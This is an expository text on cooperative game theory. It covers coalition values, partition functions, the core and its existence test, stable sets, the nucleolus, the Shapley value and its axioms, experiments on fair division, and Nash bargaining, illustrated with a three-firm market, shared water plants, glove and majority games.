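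Xiang, Luo and Yang (2025), in *The Allocation of Interests and The Maximization of Each Player's Benenfits*, object to beta because it can give a player less than the player would earn in a Nash equilibrium without cooperation, and to Harsanyi's method because several pairs of threats may be optimal and the payoff to S may differ between them. The second objection is less serious when payoff is transferable, because the difference between the two sides' payoffs is the same for every optimal pair, and the final division depends only on that difference. A harder objection to answer is that Harsanyi's method counts what a threat costs but still relies on threats, such as selling at a price of zero, that a firm may have no reason to carry out. Ray makes the same objection to von Neumann and Morgenstern's worst-case values.

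### Keeping track of every partition

All these methods assign one number to each coalition. Thrall and Lucas (1963), in *N‐person games in partition function form*, dropped that requirement. Their partition function assigns a value v(S, P) to coalition S for every partition P of the players that contains S, so a coalition's worth can depend on how the other players are grouped. They worked out the theory for games with up to three players.

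In the market, coalitions act as single sellers and play a Nash equilibrium against one another, so the profit formula fills in the whole function:

| Partition | Value of each coalition |
|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 9, 9, 9 |
| {1, 2}, {3} | 16, 16 |
| {1, 3}, {2} | 16, 16 |
| {2, 3}, {1} | 16, 16 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 36 |

Firm 1's gamma value of 9 comes from the first row of the table, and its delta value of 16 comes from the fourth. A firm that stays out gains 7 when the other two merge, which theorists call a positive externality. Ray points out that the market is an extreme case, because a coalition's value depends only on how many coalitions there are, not on who is in it.

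A partition function specifies a coalition's worth for each way outsiders might group themselves, but it still depends on an assumption about how the groups compete. For each coalition to have a single worth in each partition, every partition must lead to a unique equilibrium, or at least to equilibria that give each coalition the same total payoff. Ray works with games of this kind, partly to avoid adding the problem of multiple equilibria to an already difficult theory. A firm considering leaving a cartel must still predict which partition will result.

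A partition function also requires more numbers than a characteristic function. The market needs ten instead of seven, and a game with ten players would need 562,595 instead of 1,023, unless symmetry or a formula shortens the list.

### Which coalition forms have a game behind them

So far we have started with the strategic form, but Kalai's water plants example started with a list of values and specified no moves. Could any such list have come from a strategic game?

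A list of coalition values gives the alpha values of some strategic-form game exactly when it is superadditive. Alpha values are always superadditive, as shown above, so the condition is necessary. A simplified form of von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction for zero-sum games shows that it is also sufficient. In the simplified game, each player names a coalition that includes them. If all the members of a coalition name it, it forms, and they share its value equally. Any player whose coalition does not form gets the value of their one-player coalition.

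In this game S can guarantee v(S) by having all its members name S. The outsiders can hold S to v(S) by each naming only themselves. The members of S can then form coalitions only among themselves, and by superadditivity these are worth no more than v(S) in total. The alpha and beta values of S therefore both equal v(S).

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's version adjusts the payoffs so that they sum to zero. Chan recounts that, for general games, they added a fictitious player who absorbs the total gain or loss. This player has no influence on play but can pay the others to cooperate.

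Chan asks the same question about partition functions, but uses Nash equilibrium instead of the worst case. Each partition of a strategic game's players defines a new game, in which each coalition acts as one player and picks a joint strategy to maximize its total payoff. The strategic game implements the partition function if, for every partition, the equilibrium of the new game gives each coalition its value in the partition function.

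The main theorem covers every strictly superadditive partition function, meaning one in which two coalitions always gain by merging while the others stay grouped as they were. Players again name coalitions, but the payoffs are different:

1. A player whose named coalition does not form pays a heavy fine.
2. A player whose coalition does form gets a bonus for every player left without one.
3. If every player ends up in a coalition that formed, each coalition receives its value for that partition, split equally among its members.

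With suitable fines and bonuses, a coalition that acts as a single player does best when all its members name that coalition, whatever the other players do. Its members could also avoid the fine by naming smaller groups within it, but the coalition would earn less because groups earn more when they merge. For each partition of the players into coalitions, the game therefore has a single equilibrium, in which every coalition names itself and receives its intended value.

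With two players who are worth nothing alone and 10 together, one suitable choice of fines gives this game:

| | Player 2 names only themselves | Player 2 names both |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 names only themselves** | 0, 0 | 6, −10 |
| **Player 1 names both** | −10, 6 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better to name only themselves, so both get 0 when they act separately, but if they act as one, they name the pair and get 10. Chan's construction extends this pattern to any number of players, so each group faces a dilemma that only a binding agreement among its members can solve.

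Chan has related theorems for partition functions in which merging may bring no gain. A coalition may then have two equally good strategies that may give outsiders different payoffs, which would leave the outsiders' values undetermined. Chan removes this ambiguity by using trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which requires a strategy to remain a best response when the other players might make small mistakes. Nash equilibrium still works for an ordinary coalition form, where the ambiguity cannot arise because values do not depend on how outsiders are grouped.

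Chan describes superadditivity as the least we should expect from a partition function that comes from a strategic game, because merged players can always do what they did before. The three-firm market is a counterexample, since its partition function comes from a strategic game, yet firms 1 and 2 earn a total of 18 separately and 16 as a pair. Chan's formula for Cournot markets gives the same result when firms have equal or nearly equal costs. Chan's theorems still hold, because they only claim that superadditivity is sufficient, but they don't cover this market, which is one of the most familiar examples in the subject.

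A weaker condition does have to hold, which is that the grand coalition must earn at least as much as the coalitions in any partition earn in total, because it can copy whatever those coalitions do and has no outsiders to react to it. The market meets this condition, since the grand coalition earns 36 and the other partitions earn totals of 27 and 32. Ray thinks even this condition often fails in practice, so he often starts from a partition function without requiring a strategic game behind it.

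## Divisions that no group can overturn

Suppose the three firms can sign an enforceable contract. They will want to produce 6 units and earn 36, but first they have to agree on how to divide it. Until they sign, any firm or pair that dislikes the proposal can walk away and take what it is worth on its own. The core is the set of divisions that give no group a reason to walk away.

### The inequalities

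Write N for the grand coalition, x = (x₁, …, xₙ) for a division of v(N), and x(S) for the total that x gives the members of S. Coalition S blocks x if v(S) is larger than x(S), because S could then pay its members what x offers them and share out the rest. If v(S) is no larger than x(S), every way of dividing v(S) leaves at least one member no better off. The core therefore contains every x that satisfies

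x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

If payoff is not transferable, S blocks an outcome when it can reach a combination of payoffs that all its members prefer.

According to Serrano, the economist Francis Edgeworth called such divisions "final settlements" in 1881. Shapley and Donald Gillies brought the idea into game theory in the early 1950s.

Kalai's three municipalities, here called East, West and South, show how the inequalities work. Separate water plants would cost them 20, 30 and 50 million dollars, and a shared one would cost 80 million. An equal split would charge each about 26.7 million, and East would refuse because it can build alone for 20. East and West can build a plant together for 40, so South has to pay at least 40. East and South can build one for 60, so West has to pay at least 20. Charging them in proportion to their separate costs (16, 24 and 40) satisfies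 every group, but charging East nothing, West 30 and South 50 does too. The core therefore rules out some splits but can leave more than one.

### How the core differs from Nash equilibrium

| | Nash equilibrium | Strong equilibrium | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the modeller tests | A combination of strategies | A combination of strategies | A division of v(N) |
| Who may deviate | One player | Any coalition | Any coalition |
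| What deviators assume about the others | Their strategies stay the same | Their strategies stay the same | Whatever the modeller assumed in setting v(S) |

In the market, outputs of 2 units each are not a Nash equilibrium, because each firm would gain by secretly making more. The division they produce, 12, 12, 12, can still be in the core. A firm that leaves the talks does so openly, so its rivals no longer limit their output for its benefit. If all three then compete separately, the firm that left earns 9 instead of 12. Nash equilibrium therefore tests whether firms gain by secretly cheating when nobody enforces the contract, while the core tests whether they gain by refusing to sign a contract that a court would enforce.

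*Cores of games with positive externalities* (Chander, 2010) uses the gamma values, for which each outsider acts alone, and studies games in which every coalition faces a single equilibrium against such outsiders. If a game of this kind has a unique strong equilibrium, the equilibrium payoffs are the only division in the core, because each player's value alone equals their equilibrium payoff. These payoffs add up to v(N), so any other division would give some player less than they get alone. A game can also have core divisions without a strong equilibrium. The market has no strong equilibrium but has many core divisions under gamma.

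### A majority and a pair of gloves

Suppose three people can divide a dollar however they like if at least two of them agree. A group of two or three is worth 1, and a person alone is worth 0. In Kalai's political version, a law needs 50 votes to pass, and the three parties in parliament have 12, 38 and 49. Any two parties can pass the law, so the smallest is as powerful as the largest.

This majority game has an empty core. Each pair must get at least 1, which gives three inequalities:

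x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1, x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.

Each share appears twice, so adding the inequalities gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3. But the shares add up to 1, so the left side is only 2, and no division satisfies all three inequalities. If the three people plan to take a third each, persons 1 and 2 can take 50 cents each instead. Person 3 can then offer 60 cents to person 1 and keep 40, person 2 can outbid person 3, and so on without end.

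The glove game differs from the previous game in one number. Person 1 owns a left glove, and persons 2 and 3 each own a right glove. A matching pair sells for a dollar, and a single glove is worthless. As before, persons 1 and 2 are worth 1 together, as are persons 1 and 3 and all three. But persons 2 and 3 are now worth 0 together, because they have two right gloves.

This leaves exactly one division in the core. Persons 1 and 3 must get at least 1 between them, which leaves nothing for person 2. By the same reasoning, person 3 gets nothing, so the core is (1, 0, 0). If person 2 got 10 cents, persons 1 and 3 would have 90 cents between them and could do better by selling their own pair. In the majority game, the same change gives person 1 a veto. Hart notes in *Classical Cooperative Theory I* that voting games have an empty core unless some player has a veto.

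The result does not depend on there being a single left glove. With 1,000 left gloves and 1,001 right ones, the core still gives each left-glove owner a dollar and each right-glove owner nothing, because any one right-glove owner is dispensable. A competitive market would produce the same division, since the price of a good in surplus falls to zero. More generally, Serrano explains that competitive outcomes in an exchange economy always lie in the core, and that the other outcomes gradually drop out of the core if the economy grows by adding copies of every trader.

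The answer seems harsh on persons 2 and 3, who would do better to bargain as one seller. If they committed to this, the game would have two players, and every split of the dollar would be in the core. The original core does not reflect this possibility because it depends only on what a group can earn by leaving, and these two can earn nothing on their own.

### When a core exists

The majority game's core is empty because its pairs are too valuable compared with the whole group. Olga Bondareva (1963) and Shapley (1967, *On balanced sets and cores*) independently turned this comparison into an exact test of whether a game's core is empty.

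Imagine that each player has one unit of time to divide among coalitions. If coalition S works for a fraction λ(S) of the time, with all its members present, it earns λ(S) × v(S). The weights λ(S) are balanced if they use up every player's time exactly, so that for each player the weights of all the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem states that the core is non-empty if and only if

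Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N) for every balanced set of weights.

In other words, a core exists exactly when no timetable of part-time coalitions earns more than everyone working together full time.

The condition is necessary. If x is in the core, each v(S) is at most x(S), so a timetable earns at most Σ λ(S) x(S). Each player's share enters this sum with a total weight of 1, so the sum is v(N). It is also sufficient by the duality theorem of linear programming, which implies that the smallest total payment that satisfies every coalition equals the most that any timetable can earn. If no timetable earns more than v(N), then v(N) is enough to satisfy every coalition.

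In the majority game, suppose each pair works half the time. Each person belongs to two pairs, so the weights are balanced. The pairs would earn 3 × ½ × 1 = 1.50 dollars in total, but the three people have only 1 dollar to divide. Satisfying every pair would take exactly 1.50 dollars, with 50 cents for each person. Ray gives the general condition that if each pair is worth a and all three together are worth b, a core exists only if b is at least 3a/2. In the glove game, the same schedule would earn the pairs ½ + ½ + 0 = 1, which the three can just match.

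With three players, five timetables cover every case. Everyone works alone, or one of the three pairs works full time while the remaining player works alone, or each of the three pairs works half the time.

### One market, four cores

The core of the three-firm market depends on which set of coalition values the modeller puts into the inequalities.

| Assumption about outsiders | One firm | Two firms | Core |
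|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha or beta: they do their worst | 0 | 0 | Every non-negative division of 36 |
| Gamma: each maximises its own profit | 9 | 16 | Every division that gives each firm at least 9 |
| Lambda: as gamma, but the coalition commits first | 12 | 18 | Only 12, 12, 12 |
| Delta: together they maximise their joint profit | 16 | 16 | Empty |

Under alpha, a firm that leaves expects its rivals to flood the market, so it would accept any share, even zero, and the division 36, 0, 0 is in the core. Currarini and Marini (2014), in *Coalitional Approaches to Collusive Agreements in Oligopoly Games*, conclude that this core predicts very little about such markets. A capacity limit of 6 units per firm would raise a pair's alpha value to 9 and so cap the third firm's share at 27.

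Under gamma, each firm can insist on 9. Any two firms then get at least 18 together, so the requirement that a pair get 16 is already met. That leaves 9 for the three to bargain over, and no firm can get more than 18. Currarini and Marini prove that the gamma core contains the equal split for any number of identical firms when price falls linearly with output and each unit costs the same to produce. Under lambda, each firm can insist on 12, which uses up the whole 36, so only the equal split is possible. Under delta, each can insist on 16, and no division can satisfy all three because that would take 48.

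Demand, costs and the firms are the same in every row, so whether the core contains every division, many, one or none depends only on the guess about outsiders. Saying that the cartel is stable because it has a core is therefore mostly a claim about how the remaining firms would react to a departure.

Any reason to prefer one guess has to come from outside the core's definition. In this market, there is a reason to doubt delta, because if firm 1 left, firms 2 and 3 would earn 8 each by staying together but 9 each by separating. Firm 1 should therefore not count on their staying together, though it need not be certain that they will separate. Suppose each firm thinks that, if it left, its two rivals would stay together with probability p, and that it would find out what they had done before setting its output. It would then expect to earn 9 + 7p from leaving. The cartel's total profit of 36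 is enough to give all three firms that amount only if p is at most 3/7. The cartel can therefore survive if each firm sees some chance that its rivals would stay together, but not if it sees an even chance.

In *Cooperative oligopoly games with boundedly rational firms*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2012) study this kind of uncertainty for any number of firms. Firms in their model consider a grouping of the outsiders more likely if it would bring them more profit. The core is then non-empty if the market has enough firms. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also show that the core never shrinks when firms put more weight on outsiders splitting into many groups, since a coalition that leaves then expects more competitors and a lower profit.

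### Will a division outside the core break down?

Serrano argues that when people can form groups freely, we should not expect to see a division outside the core. Under such a division, some group could do better on its own. Its members can find this out, agree on how to share the gain, and bind themselves to the new agreement, so nothing would keep them in the old one.

This argument applies while the players are still negotiating. Once all three firms have signed an enforceable contract, a pair that could do better elsewhere can no longer leave. The argument also assumes that finding partners and drafting a rival agreement cost less than the group would gain.

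A deeper objection is that the blocking coalition may be no more stable than the agreement it rejects. If some of its members would then desert it, its threat to leave does not seem credible. *Credible Coalitions and the Core* (Ray, 1989) examines what happens if only credible coalitions can block. A single player is always credible. A larger coalition is credible if it can divide its own value in a way that no smaller credible coalition within it would block.

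Ray proved that the core stays the same under this rule, even though fewer coalitions can block. Suppose S blocks a division x by offering its members more, but S is not credible. Some credible group T inside S can then offer all its members more than S does. S's offer already gives them more than x, so T can block x by itself.

The proof covers only desertions by groups inside S. In the majority game, persons 1 and 2 can block equal thirds by taking 50 cents each, and this pair is credible because neither member can earn anything alone. But person 3 can still offer person 1 60 cents and keep 40. Ray's result doesn't cover offers from outsiders, so the objection still holds in the majority game, where it matters most.

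Serrano interprets an empty core, such as the majority game's, as strong instability. It is useful to know that, whatever the agreement, some group could gain by overturning it. But three-party parliaments do pass budgets, and an empty core gives no basis for predicting which ones. Theorists have responded with other solutions, all of which give some answer in the majority game.

The **stable set** is von Neumann and Morgenstern's own solution and is older than the modern definition of the core. One division dominates another if some coalition can secure its part of the first division by itself and all its members prefer it. A stable set is a set of divisions in which none dominates another, and which together dominate every division outside the set. Only divisions in the set count as acceptable objections, so Hart describes it as a "standard of behavior" that holds if everyone believes in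 it. In the majority game, one stable set contains three divisions: (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½). In any other division, at least two people get less than half, and they can both gain by moving to one of these three. This fits von Neumann and Morgenstern's doubt that a theory could predict which two would join. But the game has other stable sets. One gives person 3 a fixed 20 cents and contains every split of the remaining 80 between persons 1 and 2. William Lucas showed in 1968 that some games have no stable set. When the core is large, the stable set doesn't always narrow the answer. In *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (1965), Shapley proved that the core is the only stable set in convex games, in which a player adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. The market under alpha is convex, so its stable set is again every non-negative division of 36.

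**The bargaining set.** Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler proposed in 1964 to ignore objections that the other side can answer. Player i objects to player j by naming a coalition without j that can give i more and its other members no less. Player j answers by naming a coalition without i that can match what i offered to any shared partners and give everyone else in it at least their original share. The bargaining set contains the divisions at which every objection has an answer. In the majority game, with all three sharing the dollar, it contains only equal thirds. If person 1 objects to person 2 by offering person 3 an even split, person 2 can make person 3 the same offer and still get 50 cents. At shares of 20, 40 and 40 cents, person 1 can object to person 2 by offering 70 cents to person 3 and keeping 30. Person 2 would have to match the 70 and would be left with 30, less than the original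 40. According to *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set* (Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura, 2019), the bargaining set is never empty and always contains the core, but it can be large and include undesirable divisions.

The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, always selects exactly one division. Define a coalition's complaint as v(S) − x(S), the amount by which its value exceeds what its members get. The nucleolus makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. It lies in the core whenever there is one, so in the glove game it is (1, 0, 0). In the majority game it is equal thirds, and each pair has a complaint of 1/3. Iñarra and colleagues give a less symmetric example, in which the three players together are worth 42, nobody is worth anything alone, and the pairs are worth 20 (players 1 and 2), 30 (players 1 and 3) and 40 (players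 2 and 3). The half-time timetable earns 45, which is more than 42, so the core is empty. An equal split of 14 each gives players 2 and 3 a total of 28 instead of 40, a complaint of 12. The nucleolus gives the players 4, 14 and 24, which reduces every pair's complaint to 2. Iñarra and colleagues compare the rule to a planner who looks after the worst-treated coalition first. This makes it attractive to an arbitrator, but it's a weaker guide to what the players would do without one, because each pair could still gain 2 by leaving.

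## Fair division and the Shapley value

An arbitrator dividing a total needs a rule they can justify as well as a prediction of how the parties would fight over it. Serrano distinguishes predicting the payoffs that the forces at work will produce from setting normative goals and working out which payoffs meet them. Serrano uses the core to illustrate the first task and the Shapley value to illustrate the second, but notes that authors disagree about which solution belongs in which category. Equilibrium analysis of a strategic-form game only predicts. In the prisoner's dilemma, it identifies both suspects confessing as an equilibrium, whether or not either of them deserves three years in prison.

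### Three towns and one plant

The question of who should pay for the shared water plant is of the second kind. Kalai's example specifies no moves, so it can't be modelled in strategic form as it stands. A modeller could invent a negotiation between the mayors, but the answer would then depend on the invented rules.

Kalai turns the costs into a coalition form by defining a group's value as the amount its members save by building together, so a town on its own has a value of zero.

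| Towns (costs in millions of dollars) | Cost of separate plants | Cost of a joint plant | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| East and West | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| East and South | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| West and South | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| All three | 100 | 80 | 20 |

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a total. If the towns join the project one at a time, each adds some saving when it joins. A town's share is the saving it adds, averaged over every possible order of joining.

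| Order of joining | East adds | West adds | South adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, West, South | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| East, South, West | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| West, East, South | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| West, South, East | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| South, East, West | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| South, West, East | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **10** | **5** | **5** |

Subtracting these savings from the separate costs of 20, 30 and 50 gives bills of 10, 25 and 45, which add up to 80. East pays 10, rather than the 16 it would pay if the towns shared the cost in proportion to their separate costs, because no group saves anything without East.

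The arbitrator gets the same bills by averaging the costs that each town adds instead of the savings. Equal division gives different bills for costs and savings. Splitting the cost of 80 equally charges each town about 26.7, while splitting the saving of 20 equally charges them about 13.3, 23.3 and 43.3.

### The formula

Listing the orders takes too long with many players, since ten players can join in 3,628,800 orders. The formula groups together the orders that lead to the same marginal contribution. Player i's Shapley value is

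φᵢ(v) = Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that contains i, and s is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which i arrives just after the other members of S. Those members can arrive in (s − 1)! orders, and the players who come after i in (n − s)! orders. With three players the fraction is 1/3 for a player alone, 1/6 for a pair and 1/3 for all three. East's share is therefore 10/6 + 10/6 + 20/3 = 10.

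The formula does not require players to arrive in any order, and the averaging has more than one interpretation. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as an unbiased measure of a player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed coalition. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls it an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects. Neither description refers to fairness, and the case for the value as a fair division rests on its axioms.

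### Four axioms and one answer

An axiom here is a condition on a rule that assigns one division to every coalition form. Shapley's theorem, in its usual modern version, uses four:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to v(N), the value of the grand coalition.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same share.
- **Null player:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
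- **Additivity:** if the players face two games, their shares in the combined game are the sums of their shares in the two separate games.

The theorem states that exactly one rule satisfies all four, and it is the average over orders.

The proof breaks every game into simple pieces called unanimity games. The unanimity game for a group A is worth 1 to any coalition that includes all of A and 0 to every other coalition. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) gives the value of this game as 1/|A| for each member of A and 0 for everyone else. The axioms allow only this division. Players outside A add nothing, so they get nothing. The members of A are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, which must add up to 1 by efficiency.

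Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, and the weights are unique. The weight on a group is its value minus the weights of all the smaller groups inside it. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) credits this idea to Harsanyi, and theorists call the weight the group's dividend. Additivity requires the rule to share each group's dividend equally among its members and add up the results.

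In the town example, the coalition of East and West has a dividend of 10, and so does the coalition of East and South. The coalition of all three has a dividend of 20 − 10 − 10 = 0. Each dividend of 10 is split equally, so East gets 5 + 5 = 10 and West and South get 5 each, as before.

### How convincing the first three axioms are

Efficiency is a modest requirement when the grand coalition can earn the most. Serrano points out that the name is otherwise inaccurate, because the players might earn more in separate groups, while the axiom would still divide only v(N).

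Because of symmetry, the Shapley value cannot reflect differences between players that the coalition form leaves out. West and South each save 5 million dollars even if South has ten times as many residents, in which case the saving per resident is ten times larger in West. An arbitrator who cares about residents rather than towns would want unequal weights. Kalai cites work on values that drop symmetry for this and other reasons.

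The null player axiom expresses the view that reward should follow contribution, which many people do not fully hold. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) asked impartial participants to divide money among three other people. The participants knew what each pair and all three could earn. In one version, three musicians could earn $900 as a trio, and $800, $600 or $400 as duos. The Shapley value gives them $400, $300 and $200.

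Average choices respected symmetry and additivity but clearly violated the null player axiom. The choices fitted a mixture of the Shapley value and an equal split, with about 37% of the weight on the Shapley value when the recipients had earned the amounts in a quiz. In one game, two recipients could earn $60 together and the third added nothing, so that mixture would give the third about $12.60. The musicians' story raised the weight on the Shapley value by about half.

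d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, found less support for the Shapley value. They had 75 and then 74 online workers divide 60 pieces of gold among three characters in a video game, and they let the characters earn something alone, which de Clippel and Rozen had ruled out. Interchangeable characters got equal shares in 87% of divisions. A character who added nothing got nothing in only 11%. Additivity failed too. Suppose every character could earn 5 more alone while the pairs and the trio earned the same as before. By symmetry and additivity this change should not affect the division, but participants kept their division the same in only 58% of comparisons, and most of those came from people who always split equally.

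Both studies have limits. Online workers have a reason to finish quickly, and equal shares are the quickest answer. One worker remarked that players of online games usually split their loot equally. Still, both experiments found, in different settings, that people give null players something, so the null player axiom looks like one defensible principle rather than a shared intuition.

Theorists have proposed rules that can give a null player a share. The solidarity value credits each member of a coalition with the average marginal contribution of all its members instead of the member's own. In the $60 game it would give the third recipient $13.33, close to what the mixture gives. *Null player neutrality in TU-games* (2026) replaces the null player axiom with a weaker one that the Shapley value, equal division and every mixture of the two satisfy.

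### The dispute over additivity

Additivity draws the most objections. Serrano considers it the axiom with the least normative content, a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple. The other three axioms describe how to treat people within one game, but additivity links the divisions of different games, and it is not obvious why fairness should require that.

The towns' savings from the water plant can be split into two parts that together make up the original game. Any group that includes East and at least one other town earns the first part, which is 10. The towns earn the second part, another 10, only if all three join. The first part is the glove game with East holding the only left glove.

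| Rule | First part | Second part | Sum of the parts | Both parts at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 6.7, 1.7, 1.7 | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 10, 5, 5 | 10, 5, 5 |
| Nucleolus | 10, 0, 0 | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 13.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 10, 5, 5 |

Under the nucleolus, East would want two separate settlements, while West and South would want a single combined one. Under the Shapley value, nobody gains from dividing the accounts differently. This is a strong reason to accept additivity in cost-sharing, where the boundaries between projects are often arbitrary.

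This reason is weaker in bargaining. West's power to hold up the second part might well help it get a share of the first, so if the towns use whatever leverage they have, we shouldn't expect their shares to add up across the two parts.

The axiom can be weakened a little. Neyman's *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (1989) showed that the axioms still determine a game's value if they apply only to that game's subgames (the games that result when only some of its players count) and to sums and differences of them. An arbitrator therefore does not need a view about unrelated disputes. Additivity also makes the result easier to explain. Nizri, Azaria and Hazon, in *Improving the Perception of Fairness in Shapley-Based Allocations*, break a game into smaller ones whose divisions people find fair, so that the division of the original game should seem fair too.

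### Young's alternative

Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaced additivity and the null player axiom with strong monotonicity. If a game changes so that a player's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, that player's share must not fall. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule with this property. The 1985 journal version made the result well known.

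The proof uses the fact that a player whose marginal contributions are the same in two games must get the same share in both. In the glove game, for example, person 1 has the only left glove, and the dividends are 1 for the coalition {1, 2}, 1 for {1, 3}, and −1 for {1, 2, 3}.

1. Start with a game that contains only the dividend of −1 for all three. By symmetry and efficiency, each person gets −1/3.
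2. Add the dividend of 1 for persons 1 and 3. Person 2's marginal contributions do not change, so person 2 still gets −1/3. The total is now 0, so persons 1 and 3 share 1/3 equally and get 1/6 each.
3. Add the dividend of 1 for persons 1 and 2, which completes the glove game. Person 3's marginal contributions do not change, so person 3 still gets 1/6.
4. Person 2 is interchangeable with person 3 and also gets 1/6, which leaves 2/3 for person 1.

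Strong monotonicity is easier to defend to the people who pay. If a cheaper pipe raises what East adds to every group, East's bill will not go up. The nucleolus lacks even a weaker guarantee. Young cites Nimrod Megiddo's 1974 finding that it can cut a player's share when the grand coalition's value rises and nothing else changes. But strong monotonicity is no milder than the two conditions it replaces, since it implies both when combined with efficiency and symmetry. Anyone who wants to give a null player something therefore has to reject it too. Participants' divisions in d'Eon and Larson's two experiments satisfied a weaker version 89% and 96% of the time. Under that version, a player who adds at least as much as another to every coalition gets at least as much.

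### Where the value and the core disagree

The Shapley value of the glove game is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), while its core is (1, 0, 0). Persons 1 and 3 would block the Shapley allocation because it gives them only 5/6 between them, and they could sell their pair of gloves for a dollar. The core reflects how competition between the two right-glove owners would drive down their price. The Shapley value also gives weight to the arrival orders in which only one of them is present and therefore indispensable.

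In this game the Shapley value lies halfway between the core division and an equal split. De Clippel and Rozen note that this holds for every three-player game in which a player acting alone earns nothing and the core contains only one division.

The Shapley value also gives an answer when the core is empty. Serrano describes a 100-seat parliament with two parties of 48 seats and four parties of one seat, where a law needs 51 votes. No party has a veto, so the core is empty. The Shapley value gives each large party 0.3 and each small one 0.1. A small party turns a losing group into a winning one only if it arrives fourth, after one large party and two small ones. Its Shapley value is ten times its share of the seats, because the large parties compete for its vote.

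Because the Shapley value always exists, however, it can hide instability. The three firms are interchangeable, so it gives them 12 each whatever the modeller assumes about outsiders, even under the delta values, for which no division satisfies every firm. The assumption matters when the firms differ. In the earlier two-firm example, one firm produces for free and the other pays 2 per unit, and together they can earn 36. Under the alpha values, the low-cost firm gets 18. Under the gamma values, it gets about 25.3, because it would earn about 21.8 in competition and its rival only 7.1.

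The two solutions are compatible in convex games, in which a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition they join grows. In symbols,

v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for all coalitions S and T.

Shapley proved that the core of a convex game always contains the Shapley value. If players join one at a time in any order and each is paid the value they add, the resulting division is in the core. This is because each member of a coalition S joins a group that contains all the earlier members of S, and possibly other players. By convexity, the member adds at least as much to that group as they would add to the earlier members of S alone. The amounts they would add to the earlier members of S alone sum to v(S), so the members of S together get at least v(S), and S cannot block the division. The Shapley value averages these divisions over all orders, and an average of divisions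 in the core is also in the core.

The water plant is convex. The six orders lead to four different sets of bills: (20, 20, 40), (0, 30, 50), (10, 30, 40) and (10, 20, 50). These are the corners of the core. The Shapley value, (10, 25, 45), is in the middle of the core, so if the towns adopt it, none of them has a reason to build separately. The glove game is not convex, because person 2 adds a dollar when joining person 1 but nothing when joining persons 1 and 3. Kalai adds the converse, that a game is convex if the division from every order is in the core.

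### When payoff cannot change hands

The Shapley value divides a single total, so it requires transferable payoff. With two players, it gives each what they could get alone plus half of the gain from cooperating. Without transfers there may be no total to halve. Nash had already dealt with the two-player case in 1950. His bargaining solution takes the set of payoff pairs that the players can reach together and the payoffs d₁ and d₂ that they get without a deal, and selects the pair that maximises

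(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

the product of their gains.

Kalai's seller and buyer are a numerical example, because their fixed price prevents them from transferring payoff to each other. Their payoffs are (0, 3) for high quality, (3, 2) for medium, (4, 0) for low and (0, 0) without a deal, and they can reach any average of these. Nash's solution is (3, 2), because medium quality every day gives a product of 3 × 2 = 6, and mixing in either high-quality or low-quality days lowers it. The folk theorem allowed every average as an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the bargaining solution selects one of them.

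Nash derived the rule from five axioms:

- **Individual rationality:** neither player gets less than without a deal.
- **Pareto optimality:** no other reachable pair is better for both.
- **Symmetry:** if the situation looks the same from both sides, the players get the same.
- **Invariance to scale:** measuring one player's payoff in different units does not change the outcome.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the choice stays the same.

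The seller and buyer example shows why these conditions lead to the product. If we measure the seller's payoff in units of 3 and the buyer's in units of 2, medium quality becomes (1, 1), high quality becomes (0, 1.5), and low quality becomes (1.33, 0). None of these pairs sums to more than 2. Suppose the players could reach every non-negative pair with a sum of at most 2. This larger problem is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality select (1, 1). The actual problem has fewer options but still includes (1, 1), so by independence the choice remains (1, 1), which is (3, 2) in the original units.

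Aumann notes in *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value* that Nash's solution is a special case of the value Shapley proposed in 1969 for games without transferable payoff. But there is no agreed extension of the Shapley value to such games. Kalai lists three. When there are two players, two of these reduce to Nash's solution and the third reduces to the egalitarian solution, which equalises the players' gains. For the seller and buyer, the egalitarian solution gives 2.25 each, with high quality one day in four.

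The choice between equalising gains and maximising Nash's product depends partly on whether the solution should be invariant to scale. If payoffs have no common unit, "equal gains" has no meaning, and an arbitrator has to use something like Nash's product. If the payoffs are sums of money, an arbitrator can compare them and may have reasons to favour the poorer party. Kalai points out that the scale-invariance axiom also excludes information from outside the game.

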